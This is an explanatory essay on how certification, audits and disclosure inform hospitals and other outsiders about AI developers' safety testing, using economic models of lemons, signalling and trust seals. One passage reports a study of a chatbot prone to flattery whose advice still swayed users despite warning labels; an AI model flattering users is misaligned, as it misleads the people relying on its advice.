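# Certification of AI developers: how it informs outsiders and changes what insiders do

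## What certification is and what outsiders cannot see

Certification is a formal statement that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified criteria. Someone examines the thing against a written standard and vouches for the result to people who could not examine it themselves. Examples include the Energy Star label for efficient appliances, the CE mark that many products must carry before sale in the European Union, and ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management. Certification is now spreading to artificial intelligence, where almost nobody except a system's developers knows how they trained, tested and secured it.

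A hospital choosing an AI model cannot tell how carefully the developer tested it. In January 2026 OpenAI began selling hospitals a workspace called ChatGPT for Healthcare, which runs on GPT-5 models that had gone through doctor-led testing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Healthcare*. Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare AI market heats up* reports OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT Health, the consumer product it launched a day earlier. OpenAI said that more than 260 physicians in 60 countries had worked with it over two years and had reviewed model outputs more than 600,000 times. The hospital could instead buy a similar platform from Anthropic, Claude for Healthcare, which Becker's Hospital Review's *AdventHealth deploys ChatGPT for Healthcare* mentions as the rival. To choose, the hospital would want to know which outputs the physicians saw, how many they judged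 dangerous, what the company changed as a result, and whether the model on sale is the one they reviewed. It cannot learn any of this by using the product. OpenAI's testing may well have been excellent, but a company that had tested carelessly could publish the same statements.

Hospitals do run their own checks. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* draws on a small sample, interviews with 25 health system executives, and reports that 92% of their organisations evaluate outside AI tools before using them. Only 11 of the 25 had a data platform or other environment for testing, and some said that validation is difficult when the AI sits inside a vendor's own platform. Even a hospital with a good test environment can test only the model it receives, but its question was about work the developer did months earlier.

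### The parts of a certification

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) applies the management literature on certificates in older industries to AI and reviews seven early AI programmes and proposals. Its vocabulary fits the hospital example if we imagine a scheme that certifies clinical safety testing. The *object* is the thing being certified, here the testing that the model went through. The *applicant* is the party that controls the object and wants the certificate, here a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The *criteria* are the written requirements, for example that practising clinicians tested the version on sale, that their cases included children and rare conditions, and that the developer fixed or disclosed every dangerous error. An *assessor* gathers evidence and judges whether the criteria are met, perhaps a specialist firm that reads the test logs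 and interviews the physicians. A *certifier* issues the certificate, perhaps a health regulator or a standards body. The *audience* is whoever relies on the certificate, here the hospital, its insurer and ultimately its patients.

One organisation can fill several of these roles, and the assessor and certifier are often the same body. In self-certification, the applicant certifies itself. This creates an obvious conflict of interest, though Cihon and colleagues think audits and legal liability can sometimes contain it.

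*Accreditation* is formal recognition that an assessor or certifier is competent and impartial. *The Quality of Audits* (Jahn, Schramm and Spiller, 2004), a paper on food labels, describes it as a largely formal act that does not include supervising inspectors' work, which is why some schemes add further checks on the inspectors.

A scheme can certify a model, the process that produced it, the engineers or the whole company, and one of these can be good when another is not. A company with a good quality-management process can still rush out a badly tested model, so a hospital that treats a certificate for the process as a certificate for the model is mistaken.

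### Choosing a supplier and keeping watch on one

Economists call the hospital's situation an *information asymmetry*, meaning that one party knows facts that matter to another party who cannot observe them. Cihon and colleagues distinguish two problems that follow. Before signing a contract, the hospital has the selection problem of identifying a good developer among several that make similar claims. Afterwards, it has the monitoring problem of finding out whether the developer is keeping its promises.

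Selection tends to go wrong through *adverse selection*, in which an offer attracts the parties that the other side least wants. If claiming thorough testing is free and nobody can catch a false claim, every developer will claim it. Hospitals learn to ignore the claim and stop paying extra for it, so a developer that spent months on testing bears a cost that its careless rival avoided.

The problem in monitoring is *moral hazard*, the temptation to cut effort when others cannot observe it. A developer may test the fourth update to its first medical model less carefully than the original. This problem is worse for AI than for products such as refrigerators because AI products keep changing after the sale. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that changes to a model, to the software around it or to how people use it can make an accurate assessment misleading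 within days or weeks. Buyers also can't count on vendors to disclose problems. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) lists leakage of training data among the AI-specific security risks that vendors leave unreported, and adds that many health care organisations don't have a complete list of their vendors.

### Four kinds of attribute

How much the asymmetry matters depends on what the hospital wants to know. *Advertising as Information*, a 1974 article by the economist Nelson that builds on one from 1970, separates *search* qualities from *experience* qualities. A buyer can determine a search quality, such as the style of a dress, by inspection before purchase, but cannot determine an experience quality, such as the taste of a brand of canned tuna, until afterward.

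Nelson wanted to explain why anyone should believe an advertisement, and for experience qualities the answer was repeat business. In slightly simplified notation, a seller's profit is

$$\text{profit} = mI + mIr - A$$

where *m* is the margin on each sale, *I* the number of first-time sales, *r* the probability that a first-time buyer comes back, and *A* the cost of advertising. A false claim disappoints buyers and lowers *r*. Honesty therefore pays so long as lying brings no gain on the first sale, and Nelson gives two conditions, either of which is enough: belief in the claim does not raise the profit from first-time sales, or the seller can make the claim true at no cost.

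A claim about safety testing satisfies neither condition. Testing costs money, and hospitals prefer to buy from a developer they believe has tested its model. *r* also barely changes, because a hospital that never learns whether the tests took place cannot penalize the developer for skipping them when the contract comes up for renewal.

Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, called these *credence* qualities. *Credence Services* (Lantzy, Stewart and Hamilton, 2014) quotes their description of such qualities as "expensive to judge even after purchase" and illustrates all three kinds of quality with a restaurant meal. The diner can read the price beforehand and judge the taste while eating, but still won't know afterward whether the ingredients were organic. Sellers do exploit this, and the paper cites research in which as many as half of recommended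 car repairs were unnecessary.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software writes patient summaries for hospitals, advertised a rate of severe hallucinations (falsehoods made up by the model) of less than 1 per 100,000. To be 95% confident of a rate that low, a checker would need to review about 300,000 outputs and find no severe hallucinations. No single hospital is going to do that before signing a contract, but a regulator could, or a group of hospitals pooling their records. The Texas attorney general's office investigated and alleged that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" (Fierce Healthcare, *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*). The office announced a settlement on 18 September 2024 (WilmerHale, *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*, 2024).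 The settlement involved no payment, and Pieces denied any wrongdoing and denied misstating its rate.

*Potemkin* attributes are even harder to check, because not even a laboratory analysis of the product can detect them. Jahn and colleagues take the term from a 1998 work by Bodenstein and Spiller and apply it to features of production such as animal welfare or geographical origin. A follow-up article, *The Reliability of Certification* (Jahn, Schramm and Spiller, 2005), treats certification as the food industry's way of backing up claims about such attributes.

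The distinction matters because it affects whether a seller can earn trust alone. With a credence attribute, as Jahn and colleagues argue in the 2004 paper, a seller can put money at stake by building up a brand. If a consumer organisation or a competitor then tests the product and exposes a lie, the seller loses the investment, so buyers who understand this have some reason to trust the brand. No outside tester can expose a lie about a Potemkin attribute, so the investment is in little danger and gives buyers little reason to trust the brand. For these attributes, somebody has to inspect production itself.

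| Kind of attribute | When an outsider can judge it | Examples from AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Before buying, by inspection | Price; contract terms on data storage |
| Experience | After some use | Speed; whether doctors find the drafts usable |
| Credence | After many observations or at great cost | Bias across patient groups; protection of privacy across many settings; resistance to rare attacks |
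| Potemkin | Never, without inside information | How thoroughly the developer tested the model before release; whether it kept to labour standards in development |

Most of the credence and Potemkin examples come from Cihon and colleagues. The categories overlap somewhat. Lantzy and colleagues treat organic ingredients as a credence attribute, while Jahn and colleagues treat them as a Potemkin attribute. *AI Certification* lists security under both headings, which is defensible because outsiders can attack a public model to find weaknesses but can't see who inside the company has access to its files. The hospital's question about safety tests clearly belongs in the bottom row.

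### What a certificate is for, and how it fails

According to Cihon and colleagues, certification shows outsiders something of how an organisation works internally. It also motivates insiders to meet the criteria, because they get credit for doing so and are caught if they don't. This incentive depends on outsiders getting accurate information. If a careless developer can get a certificate for clinical testing as easily as a careful one, hospitals will reward both, and neither will have a reason to test more.

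Accurate certification avoids both *false positives*, where an object that does not meet the criteria is certified, and *false negatives*, where an object that meets them is refused. Drawing on earlier research, Cihon and colleagues recommend assessing continuously instead of once, and using qualified independent assessors who collect their own evidence instead of only reading the applicant's paperwork. To strengthen the incentive, they want failure to damage the applicant's reputation or sales. They also warn against making assessments onerous, because developers that would pass may then decline to take part. These recommendations conflict for Potemkin attributes, such as how a company tested its model, because only a deep inspection will reveal them and deep inspections are onerous.

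Cihon and colleagues call a mismatch between the certificate and the facts *symbol-substance decoupling*. Jahn and colleagues describe an example from the food industry, the nitrofen scandal, in which the certifying institution failed to notice that organic corn had been stored in a warehouse contaminated with pesticide. In the hospital's case, an assessor might read an orderly file of physicians' reviews without noticing that the physicians had reviewed an earlier model.

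*Means-ends decoupling* is a different failure, in which the applicant meets the criteria but doing so does not bring about the result they were written for. Suppose the clinical scheme required reviews by 200 physicians, and a developer recruited 200 who reviewed only answers about common adult illnesses. The certificate would be accurate, but a child with a rare metabolic disorder would be no safer. Cihon and colleagues imagine a rule that requires developers to use a particular demographically diverse dataset, which would hold them back once a better one appeared. They also mention performance standards that push developers to use more computing power, causing unintended environmental damage.

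More inspection helps with the first kind of decoupling but not the second. It can even make the second worse, because the criteria that are easiest to verify, the countable ones, are often the crudest proxies for safety. Cihon and colleagues would prefer schemes to try to improve the applicant's internal culture, so that its staff do the right thing in situations the rules don't cover. That is sensible, but culture is much harder to verify than the number of physicians.

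They also worried that technical criteria would become outdated, because in 2021 the methods for evaluating fairness, explainability, safety and security were still under development. They advised schemes to emphasise elements that would stay relevant longer, such as ethics training for developers, and to revise the technical criteria as the field advanced. They doubted that certifying an AI system at or above human level in many domains could work at all, because people might be powerless to act on a bad result. Such systems would have to be certified during development, while humans are still in control.

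### Disclosure, audit, certificate and licence

Outsiders can also learn about a developer in other ways. The most common is *disclosure*, in which the developer publishes information about itself. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers now commonly publish the results of pre-release tests in a "model card" or "system card", together with basic facts about training and limitations. The hospital can download one for free, but the developer chose what to include, and nobody else vouches for the contents.

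Brundage and colleagues explain that more disclosure would not be enough, because many details that bear on safety and security are confidential for good reason and most readers lack the expertise to interpret them. Readers can also rarely tell from public documents whether the company softened or withheld an unwelcome finding.

As a remedy, they propose *frontier AI auditing*, which they define as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. The auditor writes a report with a scope, conclusions, reasons and recommendations, and attaches an *assurance level*, a stated degree of confidence that depends on how much the auditor could see and check. The report need not give a pass or a fail, so readers have to decide what to make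 of the findings. For example, it might say that the physicians' reviews took place as described, that they neglected paediatric cases, and that the auditor had no access to the raw logs.

A *certificate* shows that something has met criteria fixed in advance, so readers don't have to make that judgment themselves. This is convenient for a hospital without AI specialists, but it leaves out most of what the assessor learned. Certification and auditing often go together, since an audit can supply the evidence on which a certifier decides.

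A *licence* is permission from a public authority to do something, such as sell a product, that would be illegal without it. A developer without a certificate may still sell and let customers draw their own conclusions. The distinction is less clear when a legislature makes certification compulsory, as the EU has done with the CE mark for many products, because sellers then need the certificate to enter the market.

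### How much developers leave undisclosed

Disclosure is the easiest of these, so what companies leave undisclosed is a fair indication of what the others would have to cover. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on whether they disclose a long list of facts about how they build, test and distribute their main models. The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. A middle group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google averaged 36. These three are *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (laws that use the term define it by computing power and revenue).

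Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, how people use the models, and the effects of that use. The findings on safety testing are closer to the hospital's experience. Developers tend to publish evaluation results but say little about their methods, often too little for an outsider to repeat the work. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, and a model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the ability being tested.

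Part of the fall from 58 to 41 may come from changes to the indicators, which Wan and colleagues substantially rewrote for 2025. They also had to collect the information themselves for six companies, and firms that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. The index gives companies credit for disclosing a fact but does not establish that the fact is true.

Frontier AI developers publish and revise safety frameworks, in which they commit to testing for dangerous capabilities and acting on the results. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions to find out whether a reader of the developer's own account of a revision would learn what had changed. For 64% of material changes, the account did not identify the change and its direction. The figure was 30% on a lenient standard, which gives credit for naming at least the class of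 commitment affected. An AI system did the first round of coding and Zhu adjudicated about a third of the rows, with no second human coder, so the exact percentages could shift. Practice also varies. Anthropic has published a full marked-up comparison with every revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2, so readers can see every change.

Three quarters of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. Developers did not announce 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. A hospital that read its supplier's framework when it signed the contract, and has relied on announcements since, is more likely to have missed a weakening than a strengthening.

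## How much a certificate tells an outsider

A hospital that cannot tell careful developers from careless ones will offer both the same price, and the careful ones may decide it is too low to justify their effort. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) analyzes this problem for used cars, where sellers know more about a car's quality than buyers do.

### Why good sellers leave

Some used cars are good and some are bad ("lemons"), and only the owners know which. Since buyers can't tell them apart, both kinds sell for the same price, which depends on the average quality of the cars on offer. That price is less than a good car is worth, so owners of good cars tend to keep them. The average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of middling cars withdraw too.

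Akerlof gives an example in which this continues until nobody trades. Quality, *x*, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car ought to change hands. If the price is 1, only owners who value their cars at 1 or less will sell, so the average quality on offer is 0.5. That is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. Lowering the price to 0.6 doesn't help, because the average quality falls to 0.3, which is worth 0.45 to a buyer. At any price, the cars on offer are worth, on average, at most three quarters of that price to a buyer.

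The harm comes from the difference in what buyers and owners know, so trade would resume if both could see the quality or if neither could. Akerlof adds that the harm from dishonesty includes not only the money that cheated buyers lose but also the honest business it drives out, which would have benefited both sides.

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) makes the same complaint about AI, that companies that invest heavily in safety have no reliable way to distinguish their products from those of companies that only claim to be responsible. As an invented example, suppose a hospital would pay $100,000 a year for a well-tested medical model and $40,000 for a badly tested one, and that 40% of developers test well. If the hospital can't tell which is which, it will offer the average, $64,000. If a well-tested model costs $75,000 a year to supply, the careful developers will leave, and the hospital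 will end up with a model worth $40,000.

A perfectly accurate certificate would separate careful developers from the rest. Certified developers could charge up to $100,000 and the others would get $40,000, so the careful ones would stay in the market. Akerlof lists several institutions that serve this purpose, including guarantees, brand names and the licensing of doctors, and counts school diplomas and even the Nobel Prize as certification. But the certifying body must be credible. In Akerlof's example, unreliable schools reduce their students' prospects because employers cannot rely on what the schools vouch for.

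### What a pass proves

How far a certificate should change the hospital's mind depends on five numbers. Let *p* be the share of developers that meet the criteria, whom we can call good for short. Let *a* be the share of good developers that apply for the certificate and *b* the share of bad ones that apply. Finally, let *s* be the pass rate of good applicants and *f* the false-positive rate, meaning the share of bad applicants that pass anyway. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a certified developer meets the criteria is

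$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{certified}) = \frac{p\,a\,s}{p\,a\,s + (1-p)\,b\,f}$$

The numerator is the share of all developers that are good and hold a certificate. The denominator adds the share that are bad and hold a certificate.

Suppose 100 developers apply for a certificate, 40 of them are good (*p* = 40%), and the assessor passes 90% of the good ones (*s* = 90%). If the assessor also passes 10% of the bad ones, 36 good and 6 bad developers get certificates, so a certified developer has an 86% chance of being good (36/42). If the assessor passes 60% of the bad ones, 36 good and 36 bad developers get certificates, and the chance is 50%.

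Now suppose the assessor is lax and half of the good developers don't apply, perhaps because the paperwork is burdensome. Only 18 good developers get certificates, alongside the same 36 bad ones, so the chance that a certified developer is good drops to 33%. The hospital started out believing that 40% of developers were good, so learning that a developer has a certificate should lower its opinion of that developer.

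| | Strict assessor, all apply | Lax assessor, all apply | Lax assessor, half of the good apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good developers certified | 36 | 36 | 18 |
| Bad developers certified | 6 | 36 | 36 |
| Chance that a certified developer is good | 86% | 50% | 33% |
| Chance that an uncertified developer is good | 7% | 14% | 48% |

The last row comes from counting the developers without a certificate. With the strict assessor, these are 4 good and 54 bad developers, so an uncertified developer has a 4/58, or 7%, probability of being good. With the lax assessor, the probability is 4/28, or 14%. The lax assessor's certificate is therefore more informative when it is missing, because having one raises the hospital's estimate from 40% to 50%, while lacking one lowers it to 14%. These figures depend on every developer having applied. If half of the good developers don't apply to the lax assessor,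 an uncertified developer is more likely to be good than a certified one.

A certificate counts in a developer's favour whenever *a·s* is greater than *b·f*, meaning that good developers are more likely to be certified than bad ones. The ratio of *a·s* to *b·f* measures the strength of the evidence. With the strict assessor it is 9, so the odds that a certified developer is good rise ninefold, from 2:3 to 6:1. With the lax assessor it is 1.5, and it falls to 0.75 if half of the good developers don't apply.

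In the invented market above, the strict certificate would be worth about $91,000 a year to its holder, enough to keep careful developers in business. The lax one would be worth $70,000, which is less than careful developers' costs of $75,000. So a certificate can give outsiders some information and still fail to solve Akerlof's problem.

Certificates are less reliable when few developers are good, even if the assessor is strict. If only 10 of the 100 developers were good, the same assessor would certify 9 good ones and 9 bad ones. Half of its certificates would be wrong, even though its error rates hadn't changed.

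### Trust seals on websites

This is hard to measure in practice, because an outsider who could tell which applicants deserved their certificates wouldn't need the certificates. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) avoided the problem for websites by using separate tests of how sites behaved. In the 2000s many sites displayed seals from organisations such as TRUSTe and BBBOnLine to reassure visitors about privacy. A company called SiteAdvisor used robots to test sites. The robots gave each web form its own email address and counted the messages that arrived there. They also installed every program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned it for spyware. Edelman, who disclosed a seat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, compared these results with the certifiers' membership lists for more than 500,000 of the most popular sites.

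By SiteAdvisor's tests, 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites in the sample (50 of 924) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the uncertified sites. In terms of the formula, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the seal (*a·s*), compared with about 0.38% of untrustworthy sites (*b·f*). A visitor who knew nothing else about a site should therefore have trusted it slightly less after seeing the seal.

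Sites with sign-up forms and downloads have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests and may also be more likely to want a seal, which could explain the negative association. Edelman therefore repeated the analysis using only sites that had forms or downloads, controlling for traffic and type of web address. The association shrank by about a third but remained statistically significant.

BBBOnLine's privacy seal did better, with only 3 of its 287 sampled sites (about 1%) untrustworthy. It required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau chapter and have a satisfactory complaint record, while TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. With so few untrustworthy sites, the difference from uncertified sites could be due to chance, and it was not statistically significant in the regressions. Strictness also kept the scheme small. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants, reported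 issuing only 631 privacy certificates, and closed the programme to new applicants after Edelman had completed a draft of the paper.

If visitors understood that sites with the seal were more likely to be untrustworthy, they would ignore it, and sites would stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that the seal survives because some visitors are naive and others learn slowly. A certifier's first members are reputable and give the seal a good name, and dubious sites can then profit from that name until the public notices. TRUSTe's history fits this explanation. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, against 2.2% of 319 a year later and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. However, Edelman had no test results from the 1990s and assumed that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

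### TRUSTe's reply

Edelman circulated the findings in 2006, and TRUSTe (2006) published a rebuttal that September. TRUSTe said that 12% of applicants fail to earn certification and that every certified site has to change its policies, practices or website before certification. It called SiteAdvisor a potentially useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy. It added that SiteAdvisor sometimes errs towards rating companies untrustworthy, while TRUSTe "will err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy."

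TRUSTe also addressed four sites that Edelman had named as certified. Direct Revenue's advertising software was known to install itself without consent, and a single sign-up at Maxmoolah had led to 485 emails a week. TRUSTe said both had left the programme. It said a third site had never held a seal and had appeared on its public list because of a database error. The fourth, Webhancer, still held a seal and would have to submit its tracking software to a new programme for downloads.

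Edelman responded in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that Maxmoolah had been a member for at least 13 months and Direct Revenue for at least eight, and that their practices had been bad all along. The database error had lasted at least 17 months for some of the sites. In Webhancer's case, a promise of future tests was little use to people who saw the seal in the meantime and assumed that TRUSTe had already checked.

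TRUSTe's best point is that its website seal didn't restrict how many emails a site could send or what its software could do, so a site could fail SiteAdvisor's tests and still meet TRUSTe's criteria. Edelman acknowledges this mismatch. The study therefore doesn't prove that TRUSTe misapplied its own rules in 50 cases. Some of the 50 may be cases of means-ends decoupling, in which the site met the criteria but the criteria didn't protect visitors. This is a reasonable defence of TRUSTe's assessors, but it does little to defend the seal, because visitors took it as a sign of general good conduct.

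The 12% failure rate is weak evidence that TRUSTe's screening worked. Of every 100 applicants, 88 passed, and at Edelman's rate about 5 of those were untrustworthy. If all 12 that failed were untrustworthy too, TRUSTe caught a respectable 12 out of 17, but 17% of its applicants were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites. If it failed applicants more or less at random, about 5% of them were untrustworthy and the screening achieved nothing. On either assumption, untrustworthy sites were more common among TRUSTe's applicants than among uncertified sites, which is adverse selection into certification.

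The claim that every site had to change something could well be true, and requiring those changes may be the most important thing TRUSTe did. In a comment under the rebuttal, Carolyn Hodge wrote on TRUSTe's behalf that Edelman's job was to weed out bad actors, while TRUSTe's was to make companies change their practices. A certifier can improve every firm it deals with and still issue a seal that misleads outsiders, if the firms start out bad enough.

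### What a reader needs to know

The hospital has to find out what the criteria cover before it can use the formula, because "good" means only that the developer meets them. Website visitors misread TRUSTe's seal, which covered website privacy, as a verdict on downloadable software. A hospital could make the same mistake by taking a certificate for information security as evidence that physicians tested the model on children.

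The hospital also needs to know the certificate's date and the version it covers. The Digital Trust Label, a Swiss certificate for digital services, lasts three years, with two audits in that period. That might be adequate for a website's privacy policy, but if a developer updates a medical model every few weeks, the hospital should ask which version the assessor examined and what would trigger another assessment.

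Certifiers sometimes publish a pass rate, which is helpful but easy to misread. The lax assessor in the second case above passes 72% of applicants, and half of its certificates are wrong. The strict assessor would also pass 72% if about 78% of its applicants were good, but 97% of its certificates would then be right. To tell these situations apart, the hospital needs to know who applied or how the assessor performs on cases with known answers, such as test records with planted faults.

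Information about who applies is the hardest to get. A certifier could publish how many developers applied, withdrew and failed, but it can't count the good developers that never considered applying. A hospital can get a rough idea by asking whether the best-regarded developers take part. If they don't, the hospital should find out whether the assessment is too burdensome or so easy to pass that the certificate isn't worth having.

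Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state an assurance level, to show how far readers can rely on an audit and which assumptions remain untested. This would help readers estimate the error rates. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, so the level is not a grade for the developer. The level a reader should insist on depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do, so a hospital should want a higher level for a diagnostic model than for software that drafts newsletters.

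### How people read AI labels

Most people will see only a certificate's logo and perhaps a sentence or two of explanation. Studies of how people respond to such labels on AI systems have found conflicting results.

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 302 people in Switzerland. Participants read about an AI system, rated how much they would trust it, learned about the Digital Trust Label, and then rated the same system again, this time as having earned the label. For high-stakes uses such as medical diagnosis or hiring, average trust rose from 49 to 58 on a scale of 0 to 100. For low-stakes uses such as music recommendations, it rose from 67 to 73. No comparison group rated the system twice without a label, so part of the increase could come from participants giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

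de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided that weakness by showing the label to some participants and not to others. In the largest of their three experiments, with 846 people, most of them in the UK, participants rated the competence of a labelled system at 5.1 out of 7 on average and that of an unlabelled one at 4.3. They were also more willing to use the labelled one. High stakes made no difference to the label's effect, contrary to what Scharowski and colleagues had found. In another of the experiments, a label that listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised trust more than a plain one did.

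The large experiment also tested how people rate systems without a label. All participants rated a second system, which they read had not received a certificate. Those who had just seen a labelled system rated the second one's competence at 3.9, compared with 4.2 among those who hadn't. The lower rating could be a sensible inference, as in the first two cases in the table, or it could be unfair to a developer that never applied.

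Two other studies found little or no effect. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, report that seals generally didn't change people's trust in AI systems, except among participants who trusted the issuer. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could hand any part of it to a financial adviser. One group got an automated adviser with no quality assurance. A second got an automated adviser certified by TÜV, a German testing organisation well known for inspecting cars. A third got an automated adviser with a formal verification, a mathematical proof that software has some property for every possible input. The fourth got a human adviser.

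On average, participants gave about €52,000 to the automated adviser with no assurance, €54,000 to the certified one and €56,000 to the verified one, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance. Trust didn't rise either. The verified adviser did make people feel they understood the system better, although nothing in its description explained how it chose investments.

The results may conflict because people trust a label less once someone explains its limits, though neither study set out to test this. Tausch and colleagues told participants that the TÜV certificate covered standards and processes and did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. De Almeida and colleagues told theirs that a panel of experts had verified criteria for trustworthy AI, with no such warning.

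Experience with a system can also outweigh its label. When Tausch and colleagues told participants that their investment had gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year, the result affected trust far more than the certificate had. In a study of 644 people who used an AI to identify bacterial infestations, certification at first raised trust and made people less vigilant, but these effects diminished once they had used the system, according to OwnYourAI's summary of *Certified But Imperfect*. Experience can therefore correct misplaced trust when a quality shows up in use. It doesn't help with Potemkin attributes such as the thoroughness of testing, where a hospital could go on trusting an undeserved certificate for years.

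People's ratings of trust are an imperfect guide to their behaviour. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people and a chatbot prone to flattery. Labels that disclosed the flattery slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their opinion of its objectivity, but had limited effect on how much its advice swayed them. A certificate might work differently from a warning, but a certifier that measures success by what people say about its label could easily overestimate how much the label changes their decisions.

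People may also misunderstand the criteria. Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people about the four headings on the Digital Trust Label. Eleven said the definition of "security" matched what they had in mind, but only two said the same of "fair user interaction", which covers equal treatment and no price discrimination based on users' data. Several wanted to know how accurate the AI was, which the label didn't address, and some worried that a label without accuracy figures would encourage blind trust. In the interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), one participant distinguished between trusting AI and trusting a label, and many liked the idea of a central issuer.

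Whether people trust labels too much or too little depends on how good the labels are, which the experiments don't establish. If we loosely treat the trust scale as a probability, a rise in trust from 49 to 58 would be about right for a lax certificate but far too small for a strict one. De Almeida and colleagues told participants about the criteria and the expert panel but not how many applicants had failed, so even a careful reader couldn't have told whether the label was strict or lax.

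## How credit and the risk of exposure change insiders' conduct

A developer decides how thoroughly to test a medical model long before any hospital sees a certificate. Suppose its safety team wants three more months to test the model on rare childhood disorders. The delay would cost money, and hospitals would pay the same price either way because they can't see the tests, which creates moral hazard. A certificate helps only if the benefit of passing or the harm from failing is large enough to change the developer's decision.

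### Why developers do too little safety work

Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early to keep a release on schedule. Competition adds to this pressure. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a developer that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

Better information would solve only part of the problem, because many harms from AI fall on people who aren't customers. For example, when someone uses an image generator to make intimate pictures of a person without consent, the victim isn't the one who bought the product. A certificate could show that the developer had worked hard to prevent this, but its customers might not pay extra to protect strangers. Companies also have less reason to prevent harms that are spread across many people, delayed or hard to trace.

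A developer may invest too little in safety even when its customers can see its work and suffer from its mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) shows this with a mathematical model in which one AI provider sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers but the provider's doesn't. The provider still gains from safety work, because a safer model lets it negotiate higher fees. But it bargains with each agency separately and gets only part of the benefit, so it may invest less than would maximize the industry's combined profit. The agencies would then be willing to pay for more safety as a group, but separate negotiations don't produce that deal. Tsoy considers everyday errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophic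 risks.

The case that AI developers underinvest in safety is still mostly theoretical. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and based its concern on economic principles and studies of other fields.

### Certificates that reveal quality without improving it

Outsiders can learn a lot from a certificate that has no effect on anyone's safety work. The classic analysis, Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), concerns employers who can't tell how productive an applicant will be. Some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and education changes neither figure. Counting effort as well as money, *y* units of education cost a less productive worker *y* and a more productive one *y*/2.

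Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *y\** units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who gets the education ends up with 2 − *y\**, so the education isn't worth getting if *y\** is more than 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − *y\**/2, so it is worth getting if *y\** is less than 2. If *y\** is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the education, so employers can infer each worker's productivity from whether they have a diploma, even though the education has made nobody more productive.

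This sorting can leave every worker worse off. Suppose a quarter of workers are less productive and *y\** is 1.2. Without diplomas, employers would pay everyone the average, 1.75. With diplomas, the less productive workers get 1, and the others get 2 minus 0.6 in education costs, or 1.4. *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling* (Autor, 2016) concludes that a free market can produce too much information, because it may be worth less to society than it costs to disclose.

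An AI certificate could work in the same way. Suppose certification requires orderly records of every safety test. A careful developer already has them, while a careless one would have to reconstruct or invent them, so the certificate could distinguish the two. Hospitals would benefit, and the higher prices they'd pay careful developers might keep those developers in business. But each developer would test as much as before.

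Whitmeyer (2026), in *Labels*, argues that grades, ratings and credentials are prizes as well as sources of information. In Whitmeyer's model, as in Spence's, the effort of winning a label doesn't improve the winner. Each extra grade gives applicants something more to compete for. The effort this adds equals the extra reward for reaching that grade multiplied by "mimicry pressure", which reflects how much effort higher applicants must make to keep lower ones from imitating them. A gold tier for AI developers would therefore need to be very informative to be worthwhile, unless the developers' effort went into real safety work.

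### When doing the work pays

To see when a certificate changes conduct, suppose a developer has joined a scheme and is deciding whether to do the testing that the criteria require. The work costs *c*. Passing brings a gain *R*, such as extra sales, and failing brings a loss *L*, such as customers who leave. The developer passes with probability *s* if it does the work and with probability *f* if it doesn't. If it passes without doing the work, someone later finds out with probability *d*, and the developer then suffers a penalty *D*.

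Before any fee for the assessment, its expected profit from the scheme is

$$\text{if it does the work:}\quad sR - (1-s)L - c$$

$$\text{if it skips the work:}\quad fR - (1-f)L - f\,d\,D$$

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the developer does the work if

$$(s-f)(R+L) + f\,d\,D \ge c$$

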